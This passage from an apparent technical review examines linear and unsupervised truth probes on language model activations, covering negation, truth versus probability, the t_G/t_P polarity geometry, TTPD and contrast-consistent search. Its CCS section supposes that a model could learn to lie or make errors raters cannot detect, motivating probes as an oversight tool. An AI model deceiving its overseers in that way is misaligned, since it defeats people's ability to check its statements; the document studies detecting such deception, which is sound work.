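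A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone can make good forecasts by reversing his tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them.

Marks and Tegmark therefore changed the activations directly. They computed the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, then added it while the model read a false statement about a Spanish word. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a true one. With a direction computed from affirmative statements about cities, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 0.77, and including the negated statements raised this to 0.85. The model's answers therefore depend on activations along this direction. But a direction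 separating probable from improbable text reached 0.70, so the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on truth rather than probability.

### Truth and probability

Azaria and Mitchell argued that the probability a language model assigns to a sentence is a poor guide to its truth, because long sentences and rare words lower it. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The probe gave the false sentence a score of 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

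A probe is more likely to pick up probability instead of truth when all the sentences follow one template, because their lengths and wording are then similar. For affirmative statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.95, even higher than for cities. A probe could score almost perfectly on these statements by detecting only how probable the text is.

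Adding "not" reverses the correlation between truth and probability, to −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true but improbable, because few texts would contain such a sentence. A probe that tracks probability will therefore rank most negated statements incorrectly, so a probe that ranks both affirmative and negated statements correctly must be using something else.

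Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable text from improbable text. They took passages that stated no facts, written by a smaller model, and ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. These probes were accurate on affirmative statements about Spanish words but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

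These tests separate truth from probability, but they don't show what an inverted probe has learned in place of truth. Negation reverses how truth relates both to a sentence's probability and to whether its terms belong together, so either could explain results like Levinstein and Herrmann's. A misspelling can help distinguish them. When Azaria and Mitchell misspelled "Durant" as "Duarnt" in "Kevin Durant is a basketball player", the sentence's probability fell by a factor of more than 100 billion, but the probe still classified it as true with a score of 0.71, which is evidence against raw probability in this one case.

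Marks and Tegmark accept that their data cannot separate truth from what is commonly believed, because they chose uncontroversial statements. They therefore answer the criticism about negation, but not the wider argument that a probe may be detecting something that correlates with truth.

### Unfamiliar wording

A probe may fail on new sentences because the model no longer clearly separates true from false, or because the model represents their truth in a way the probe didn't learn to detect. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, distinguished these possibilities by training new probes on the altered sentences as well as testing on them. If even a new probe fails, the first explanation is more likely.

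They altered sentences in five ways: adding typos, scattering punctuation, reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French or Spanish, and negating them. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered sentences were. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The tests covered ten models and four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

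On Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered sentences, probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. When typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less familiar, AUROC fell roughly in step with the rise in perplexity. Translation reduced AUROC sharply without making the text measurably less familiar. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, had the steepest decline, so the better transfer that Marks and Tegmark found in larger models doesn't extend to every change of wording.

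Negation was the exception, leaving both perplexity and AUROC unchanged. Haller and colleagues concluded that earlier failures on negated sentences came from the trained probes rather than the model's representations.

This conclusion goes somewhat too far. A probe trained only on negated sentences is ambiguous in the same way as one trained only on affirmative sentences, with the sign reversed. It can score perfectly by detecting whether the earth, orbiting and the sun belong together and giving the opposite answer. The result shows that the activations contain enough information to classify negated sentences when a probe is trained on them, but not that the model represents truth in the same way for both polarities.

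### The probe, its training data or the model

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

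The test was lenient. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass, so a probe could pass by ranking true statements above false ones only slightly more often than chance. The trend is clear, but a probe that passes on all six topics may still be too unreliable to use.

How well a probe handles negation also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Probes trained on the middle layers worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers mostly hold surface features.

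Choosing a later layer does not fully solve the problem, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers in LLaMA 30B and still got accuracies below chance. They used an older model and less uniform sentences, and they read the activations at the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences could have contributed to the low accuracies.

The clearest evidence that the model matters comes from comparing versions of the same model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes to simple affirmative statements before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example conversations. On negated statements, the probes for the untuned OLMo 2 and Apertus models had AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 (converted from the paper's own measure). After fine-tuning, new probes fitted in the same way reached 0.69 and 0.98. Both sets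 of probes were trained on the same kind of sentences, so the change must have come from the model.

This partly answers whether training can make truth easier to probe, but only for general fine-tuning, not for a method aimed at negation such as ALiT. Laubrock read the activations at the end of a prompt that asked whether the statement was true. The result may not hold for statements presented without that question, because Poulis and colleagues found that asking such a question substantially changes the direction a probe learns.

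The training data and the model both contribute to this failure. A probe can fit affirmative sentences by reading either truth or a feature that correlates with it, and the model and layer determine which is easier to read. Developers can't easily change how a model represents truth, but they can add negated sentences to a probe's training set. *Social Priors* (2026) did this for Qwen3-32B, using a method that separates truth from polarity, and got an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones. For a new model, a developer would still need to test the probe on both polarities, using negated sentences about facts that were not in the probe's training set.

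## Separate directions for truth and for polarity

Probes trained on affirmative statements often score false negated statements above true ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers a geometric explanation. True and false affirmative statements separate along one direction in a model's activations, and true and false negated statements separate along another. Both directions combine a general truth direction, t_G, with a polarity-sensitive direction, t_P.

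### A formula for the activations

The explanation treats the activations at the end of a statement as a sum:

activation = μ + T × t_G + T × P × t_P

T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. P is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. μ is an average activation. It must be computed separately for the affirmative and negated statements on each topic, because the topic and the word "not" both shift the activations regardless of whether the statement is true.

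The term with t_G depends only on truth, while the term with t_P depends on the product T × P, which is the XOR column of the Paris table in numerical form.

Putting in the two values of P gives

affirmative: activation = μ + T × (t_G + t_P)

negated: activation = μ + T × (t_G − t_P)

These two lines also show how to estimate the directions. Half the difference between the average true and the average false affirmative statement is t_G + t_P. The same calculation on negated statements gives t_G − t_P. Half the sum of these two results is t_G, and half their difference is t_P. Vicidomini calculated the directions this way, apart from the scaling.

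For a single topic, the formula always fits the averages, because any two vectors can be written as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. The testable claim is that the same t_G and t_P work for many topics. Bürger and colleagues call the pattern universal because they also found it in several models.

### Why a probe inverts

A probe trained on affirmative statements will point roughly along t_G + t_P. Its score for a new statement is the dot product of that direction with the activation, after subtracting μ. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, affirmative statements score

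T × (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

where |t_G| is the length of t_G. Negated statements score

T × (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = T × (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

These are the mixed probe's scores described earlier, (a + b)T for affirmative statements and (a − b)T for negated ones, with a = |t_G|² and b = |t_P|². When t_P is longer than t_G, a − b is negative, so the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. When the two are equally long, every negated statement scores zero, whether it is true or false.

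Suppose t_G has length 3 and t_P has length 4. Only two coordinates matter, the position along t_G and the position along t_P.

| Sentence | Position | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (3, 4) | 25 | 9 |
| Paris is in Australia. (false) | (−3, −4) | −25 | −9 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−3, 4) | 7 | −9 |
| Paris is not in Australia. (true) | (3, −4) | −7 | 9 |

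The first probe separates the affirmative pair by 50 points, but it separates the negated pair by 14 points in the wrong direction. A probe along t_G alone classifies all four statements correctly, with a narrower gap on the affirmative pair. Someone who tested the two probes only on affirmative statements could well prefer the first, even though it fails on negated ones.

The AUROC on negated statements falls less when there is more noise. If each coordinate varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 2, the first probe's AUROC is almost exactly 1 on affirmative statements and 0.16 on negated ones. With a standard deviation of 5, they are 0.92 and 0.35. An AUROC close to 0 on negated statements therefore means that t_P is longer than t_G by a wide margin compared with the noise.

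The condition for inversion is the same whatever the angle between the two directions, because the cross terms cancel in the calculation for negated statements. The directions are at right angles exactly when true and false statements lie equally far apart in both polarities, that is, when negation doesn't make truth harder to separate. A real probe may also put less weight on noisy coordinates, and the condition then depends on the lengths of the two directions relative to the noise.

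The formula also gives a way to compare the lengths of t_G and t_P without a probe. The dot product of the affirmative and negated truth directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so a negative cosine between them means that t_P is longer. In layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are at right angles there, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. This is consistent with the affirmative direction's AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements in the same model. t_G alone reached an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements about facts left out of the fitting.

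### TTPD: a classifier built on the two directions

Bürger and colleagues turned the explanation into a classifier called TTPD, for "Training of Truth and Polarity Direction". Training takes labelled true and false statements of both polarities on several topics, and has five steps:

1. Subtract from each activation the average for its topic and polarity.
2. Find the t_G and t_P that best reproduce the results, by least squares.
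3. Train a second linear classifier to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. Its weights give a polarity direction.
4. Project every original activation onto t_G and onto the polarity direction, which leaves two numbers per statement.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts truth from those two numbers.

The polarity direction in step 3 encodes only whether a statement contains a negation, not whether the statement is true. It differs from t_P, which encodes truth and polarity combined. TTPD estimates t_P only to keep it out of t_G, then discards it.

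The polarity direction is useful because "not" can move the scores of true and false statements along t_G up or down together. Suppose true and false affirmative statements score 9 and −9, while true and false negated ones score −3 and −21. True statements score higher than false ones within each polarity, but a cut-off of 0 would label every negated statement false. With polarity as a second input, the logistic regression can use a cut-off of 0 for affirmative statements and −12 for negated ones, without anyone labelling new statements as affirmative or negated.

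Bürger and colleagues report that TTPD classified 94% of factual statements correctly and did about as well on lies that models generated themselves. It also generalized to topics that were missing from its training data. TTPD could have a high average and still be weak on one polarity, so Vicidomini's separate figure for negated statements is clearer evidence that t_G solves the problem of inversion.

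A harder test in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gave worse results. It ran TTPD and several other methods on 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and about half were negated. Many of the statements were about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and the right label for these was "neither". TTPD could give that label by abstaining when it had no clear verdict.

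The probe did moderately well on the kind of statement it was trained on and poorly on the other kinds. Like simpler probes, it often labeled statements about invented things confidently as true or false. Its scores aren't comparable with the 94%, because the test had three labels instead of two and the medical and dictionary facts were more obscure. The error points to a gap in the formula, which gives T only two values and doesn't determine where a statement without a truth value will lie.

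Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one classifier for "true" and another for "false" and found that the two did not point in exactly opposite directions. They would have done so if statements about unknown things lay halfway between true and false, so the result suggests that these statements differ from true and false ones in a direction of their own.

TTPD did better in the test of whether the model uses the direction. This test shifted the activations of an unfinished statement along each method's direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. On a standardized scale, TTPD's direction had an effect of 0.41, close to the best method's 0.44. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements had an effect of only 0.16.

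### The balance changes from layer to layer

Poulis and colleagues measured what share of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along t_G and t_P at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of it and t_G for about 0.10. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share, and t_P's share was shrinking.

The derivation predicts how a probe trained on affirmative statements will perform on negated ones in each of these layers. In the formula, the variation along a direction is proportional to the direction's squared length, so the shares of variation can stand in for |t_G|² and |t_P|². At layer 7 the bracket for negated statements is 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, so the probe should be strongly inverted. At layer 12 the bracket is about zero, so the probe should be near chance. After that it should rank negated statements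 correctly. These predictions match the near-zero AUROCs in layers 4 to 10 and the recovery in the middle layers.

A probe that detected only "not" would have an AUROC near 0.5 on negated statements. To reach 0, a probe has to combine truth and polarity, as t_P does. So the claim by Poulis and colleagues that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity can't be literally right.

A simpler description is that the early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together but have not yet combined this with "not". This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that, in the base version of the same model, the attention heads that combine "not" with the word it negates were concentrated around layer 14. Their prompts asked for an animal or a substance rather than presenting a complete statement, so the match is only suggestive.

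Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where the two directions happen to be about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth. The pattern may still be universal in the sense that it occurs in many models, but a developer can't assume that a direction is as strong in other layers as in the one they measured.

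The usual way of choosing a layer doesn't solve this. Researchers often pick the layer where the distance between the true and false averages is largest compared with the spread within each group, but Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks. Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers on, while probes for arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate only in much later layers.

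Truth directions also failed to carry over to statements that required counting. The researchers trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, which a model can judge without counting. The probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model did encode the information, but along a different direction.

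### More capable models and later layers

Bao and colleagues report that whether a probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones depends on how capable the model is. Their control experiment supports the view that pretraining creates the truth direction. Their probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights.

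But they probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12 (counting from zero), which is at or next to the point where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong. Near that point, small differences between topics determine whether a probe scores above or below 0.5, so beating chance on four topics and failing on two is about what one would expect. Probes a few layers later in the same model might have beaten chance on all six.

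The choice of layer can't explain everything. Llama-2-7B also has 32 layers, and Bao and colleagues also probed it at layer 12, where it failed on every topic, so the two models differ even at the same depth. Vicidomini's results also suggest that layer choice isn't the full explanation, because in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, t_P was still the longer direction at layer 14 of 28.

In stronger models, t_G may therefore overtake t_P at an earlier layer, which would explain the effects of both capability and depth. In some weak or old models, t_G may never overtake t_P, which would account for Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance results in the last layers of LLaMA 30B. Nobody has yet tested this directly by measuring both directions at every layer in a range of models. If this is right, a developer could use a few hundred labelled statements of each polarity to find the layer where t_G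 overtakes t_P, then place the probe well after it.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

In most of these experiments the model only reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes on the last token. For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", the new probes' directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Different wordings of the question gave much the same directions.

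Control experiments narrow down the cause. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference. Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer:" produced directions close to those for the plain statement. Replacing the question with random words ("Green table running bright") while keeping "Answer:" changed the directions less than the question did, and left the pattern of transfer between tasks roughly as it was for plain statements. The full effect therefore needs both the question and "Answer:". With both present, the probe may pick up the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to produce, in addition to or instead of the model's assessment of the statement.

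The one clear benefit of asking the model to judge correctness was better transfer from two-step arithmetic to simple, negated and joined facts. Probes trained on the arithmetic transferred only weakly when the model just read the statements, but their average AUROC on those facts was 0.96 when the prompt included a question. The question seems to make the model represent different kinds of truth more similarly, though it didn't help probes transfer to the counting tasks.

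The change of direction is a risk for a probe already in use. Probes trained on plain statements lost accuracy on statements inside a question, and for affirmative and negated facts the losses were sharp in particular layers. The losses were less general than directions at right angles might suggest. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two probes can have quite different weights and still rank most statements alike, so comparing their results is more informative than comparing their directions.

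### Premises that the text calls incorrect

Negation can also appear in the context before a statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how truth probes score a statement (the hypothesis) when it follows related statements (the premises). Each premise was labelled "is correct" or "is incorrect". For example, one prompt gives the picture description "Four children are playing in some water" with one of these labels, followed by the claim "The children are wet".

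The claim should become more probable if the description is correct, and should score about the same as it does with no premise if the description is incorrect. The table gives average scores in Llama-2-7B for claims that follow from their premises, from logistic regression probes trained with premises marked correct. The last column averages over all claims, including those that contradict their premises.

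| Source of the statements | Premise "correct" | Premise "incorrect" | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Descriptions of pictures | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Calling the premises incorrect removed most of their effect for the science questions but less than a quarter of it for the pictures. Another probe, trained without any premises, scored the picture claims slightly higher after a description labeled incorrect (0.71) than after one labeled correct (0.67).

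This looks like the original failure again. When every premise in the training data is marked correct, "true given the premise" and "fits the wording of the premise" always agree, so the probe can't learn to distinguish them. The pictures also allow a more charitable reading, because a description can be incorrect in a single detail. If there were really five children in the water, the description would be incorrect but the children would still be wet. The scope of "incorrect" is as unclear here as the scope of "not" in "She didn't marry him because he's poor".

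The science premises raise a different problem because most are facts the model may have learned in training. If a text says that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect, the model could follow either the text or its training. Schouten and colleagues measured both tendencies. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version depended more than the base version on whether the text called a premise correct. This complicates oversight because a probe on such a model may reflect what the conversation has asserted rather than what the model would otherwise represent as true.

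For many probes trained without premises, an unrelated or random-character premise shifted the score about as much on average as a relevant one. Training with premises roughly halved this effect in some cases but didn't remove it. A change in a probe's score after a denial is therefore only weak evidence that the model has taken the denial into account.

The researchers also changed the premises' activations in Llama-2-13B. Pushing a premise towards "false" along a truth direction lowered the scores of claims that followed from it, by up to about 10 percentage points, and raised the scores of claims that contradicted it. The model therefore seems to use these directions to draw inferences, though the modest effect suggests that it also uses other information.

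### How many directions truth needs

A single direction can be enough for a probe that has to work on both affirmative and negated statements only if that direction is t_G. In July 2026 Vicidomini asked how much of truth a single direction captures even without negation. The study used pairs of statements that differ in content, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted one statement's activations from the other's, then used singular value decomposition to find the direction along which these differences were largest overall. The method needs true/false labels only to decide which end of the direction to call "true".

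The table compares this direction with an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension. The figures are AUROCs for layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | Single direction | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts (45 pairs) | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact (250 pairs) | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA (250 pairs) | 0.638 | 0.841 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, and the model could complete only 32% of a sample of them correctly. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more directions when a model knows less, but the evidence is thin, because the gap between the two methods grew only from 0.051 to 0.062. Vicidomini later measured 14 models and concluded that within each family the gap shrinks as knowledge grows. Knowledge can't explain the results for Gemma-2-2B, where the base version completed 71 of 200 facts and had a gap of 0.098, while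 the instruction-tuned version completed 69 and had a gap of 0.007.

The last row of the table is better evidence for a related point, that the best direction for one kind of fact is not the best for another. Mixing two kinds of material widened the gap to 0.203. Vicidomini fitted separate directions for different categories of fact and found that their arrangement was similar across models. A single truth direction fitted to many topics is therefore partly a compromise between them.

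Vicidomini also applied the method to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. The leading direction closely matched t_P (a cosine of 0.959) but not t_G (0.157). Vicidomini presents this as a way to find the polarity-sensitive direction without polarity labels, but the formula suggests that it finds t_P only when t_P is longer than t_G. Affirmative pairs differ by 2(t_G + t_P) and negated pairs by 2(t_G − t_P), so in an equal mixture, if t_G and t_P are at right angles, the leading direction is the longer of the two. In this model t_P was longer, as the negative cosine had shown. In a later layer of a stronger model, the same method should find t_G instead.

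### Whether t_G is a single feature

Fitting t_G to both affirmative and negated statements removes one feature that can be mistaken for truth, but others may remain. Suppose a model has a feature for the XOR of "is true" and "is in French". If all the training statements are in English, this feature matches truth perfectly, and the fitted t_G will include it. On French statements, its relation to truth reverses, just as t_P's does under negation.

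The earlier derivation also covers this case. Suppose the fitted direction is the sum of a core truth direction and three such features, all at right angles, with squared lengths of 4, 2, 2 and 2. On text like the training data, the score is T × (4 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 10T. Each feature that reverses changes a +2 to a −2, so the score is 6T after one reversal, 2T after two, and −2T after three, when the probe inverts. Testing one change at a time would miss this inversion, because it takes all three reversals.

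The instruction experiments suggest that features of this kind exist. Adding a question to the prompt changed the truth direction about as much as negation does at layer 12, where the affirmative and negated directions are also roughly at right angles. The evidence from translation is less clear, because Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the translated statements, which would hide any reversal.

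The main evidence for t_G is how well it generalises from simple training data. Bürger and colleagues fitted it to short statements ending in a full stop, and it still worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, statements ending in an exclamation mark and lies told in conversation. A direction made up largely of reversible features would probably have failed on at least one of these. The steering results also show that the model's output depends on the direction, but this would also be true if the direction were a mixture of features that the model uses separately.

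No experiment can establish that t_G is elementary, because it would have to test t_G under every possible change in the text. Developers can make t_G safer by varying the language, form and setting of the training statements as well as their polarity, and by testing combinations of these changes. This protects only against features that someone has thought to vary, and polarity was not one of them until Levinstein and Herrmann negated Azaria and Mitchell's statements in 2023.

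## Contrast pairs and unsupervised truth detection

The probes in the last two sections learned from sentences that people had labelled true or false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) replaces these labels with the rule that exactly one of a statement and its denial is true. How well this works depends partly on how researchers write the denial.

### Why train without labels

People most need a truth probe for claims they can't check, but they can't reliably label those claims to train one. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained to produce answers that people rate highly may learn to make errors the raters can't detect. If the same people label a probe's training data, the probe learns their mistakes too.

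Burns and colleagues, who introduced CCS, give the example of a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other. The model might learn to lie in ways that nobody can spot from its messages, while its activations still differ between its true and false statements.

### How CCS works

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair. For a film review, the two answers might be "Positive" and "Negative".

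CCS then runs every text through the model and records the activations at the last token. The activations within a pair differ in two obvious ways, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. In a step called normalisation, CCS removes the first difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they consider that less important.

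A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when the smaller output is 0. Each term has a useless solution when used alone, as the first two rows of this table show.

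| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows illustrate Levinstein and Herrmann's point that the probe's outputs don't measure the model's confidence in a statement. Training always favours 0.99 over 0.6, however uncertain the model is. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports that a probe with outputs clustered around 0.5 was right on 98% of one dataset, while another with much more confident outputs was right on only 52%.

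To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high result means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. CCS's reported accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%. They also propose a way to choose the reading without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group where the probe puts the joined statement is then the false one, provided the model handles "and" correctly.

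### First results

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for asking the models directly and 84% for a probe trained with labels. CCS was less accurate on GPT-J, at 62%. This was the only model tested with the decoder-only design of the GPT and Llama families, which has no separate component for reading the input.

Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80% to 71%, but CCS stayed accurate (82% before and 84% after). However, correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models, so the added text may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to say things that were represented as false in its activations. They did not test models that were actively lying.

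Much of the success comes from the contrast pairs rather than the loss. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical, so subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of what is unrelated to the answer. Fry and colleagues found that, averaged over five datasets, probes pointing in random directions got 64% right, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for probes trained with labels.

### A probe that only detects "not"

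Contrast pairs can also consist of a sentence and its negation. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one. Its loss on every pair is

(1 + 0 − 1)² + min(1, 0)² = 0

The degenerate solution that CCS has to avoid is a probe that calls every affirmative sentence true and every negated one false. No probe can have a lower loss, but if half of the affirmative sentences are true, this one's accuracy is 50%.

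The four Paris sentences form two such pairs, and each column of the earlier table corresponds to a possible probe.

| What the probe detects | Outputs for "is in France" and "is not in France" | Outputs for "is in Australia" and "is not in Australia" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Affirmative polarity | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| City and country belong together | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 |

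Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) heavily penalizes a probe that inverts on negated sentences after training on affirmative ones, because such a probe gives the same output to both sentences in a pair. Pairs formed with "not" therefore protect against inversion without any labels, since their sentences differ along the general truth direction t_G but not along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. But a probe that only detects "not" also gives the two sentences opposite outputs, so the loss can't separate truth from polarity, and normalisation has to remove the polarity difference.

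Normalisation rules out the degenerate solution for a linear probe. After normalisation, the affirmative and negated activations each average zero. The probe's raw score, before conversion to a number between 0 and 1, is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so its average is the same for both groups. It therefore can't be high for every affirmative sentence and low for every negated one. The probe could come close only if a few extreme scores balanced all the others.

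A nonlinear probe has no such restriction, because two groups with the same average can still have distributions with different shapes. Suppose that along one coordinate, half of the affirmative sentences lie at −1 and half at 1, while half of the negated sentences lie at 0, a quarter at −1.41 and a quarter at 1.41. Both groups have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so subtracting the average and rescaling doesn't make them alike. No single cut-off separates them, but a small neural network can learn that values near −1 and 1 indicate affirmative sentences.

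### Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS test

Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on LLaMA 30B with pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", taken from their sentences about scientific facts and companies. They normalised the activations by subtracting the means and dividing by the standard deviations. Accuracy was between 50 and 57% in all their training runs, although the loss was low. The detailed figures in the table come from nonlinear probes with one layer of 100 neurons.

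| Layer | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, so these probes met the training objective almost perfectly. About half of the affirmative sentences and half of the negated sentences are true, so a truth probe should average about 0.5 on each group. The averages of 0.97 and 0.04 at layer 60 show that the probe learned to detect negation, as did the probe at layer 56. The probe at layer 52 reached a low loss in some other way, also unrelated to truth.

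### "Yes" and "No" instead of "not"

Burns and colleagues mostly formed their pairs with answer labels such as "Yes" and "No" rather than by adding "not", and they used linear probes. The test on LLaMA 30B therefore doesn't show that CCS fails in the setting they reported results for. Levinstein and Herrmann write that other versions of their experiment gave similar outcomes, but they published detailed figures only for the nonlinear probes, so it's hard to tell how much each difference mattered.

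Normalisation probably works better on pairs that differ in their answer label than on pairs that differ by the word "not". The two texts in a "Yes" and "No" pair are identical up to the label, which comes at or near the token where researchers read the activations. The label's effect there is likely to be similar for every question, so subtracting an average removes most of it. The word "not" comes earlier, and its effect varies from sentence to sentence because it depends on the words "not" combines with. Subtracting the average doesn't remove that variation, which a flexible probe can use.

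The criticism applies more strongly to the idea behind CCS, that few features other than truth are consistent across negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were consistent across negation but still failed to identify truth.

Answer labels don't remove the dependence on negation either. If an overseer puts "Yes" and "No" after a medical chatbot's statement that two drugs do not interact, the model still has to combine "not" with "interact" before its activations can show which answer is right.

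### What the two losses do

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested linear CCS probes on nine datasets with Llama-2-7B. Accuracy was 99% on statements about cities but about 54% on RTE, a set of entailment questions. On some datasets, accuracy depended heavily on the random starting point of training.

They then trained probes with only one of the two losses, using the five datasets on which CCS had worked well. Accuracy was between 60 and 70% with the consistency loss alone, and between 81 and 100% with the confidence loss alone, which is close to the results for full CCS. So the consistency loss, which expresses the rule about negation, contributes less than the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues added to prevent outputs of 0.5.

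The consistency loss is easy to satisfy along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because every output is then close to 0.5 and any two add up to about 1. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation. Together, the two losses favour the most prominent feature that differs within the pairs, which is truth on the simpler datasets.

COPA is a dataset about causes and effects. In one item, the event is "A man cut in front of me in the long line" and the two possible effects are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". On this dataset, the main direction that Schouten and Bloem found separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time, while CCS averaged 59% and reached 68% in its best run. The activations contained information about the right answers, but sentiment was more prominent.

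Schouten and Bloem found these directions by direct calculation instead of gradual training. Their method looks for directions along which the two texts in a pair lie on opposite sides, and gives each direction an eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly it separates them. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. If several are large, CCS may find the wrong feature, and a developer can see this risk without using labels. When the researchers applied the method to all four forms of statements about cities, the first three directions matched the three columns of the Paris table: truth, whether the city and country belong together, and polarity.

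### Why consistency cannot isolate truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no rule of logical consistency can identify truth by itself. Let x be a statement and P any property, such as being commonly believed. Then

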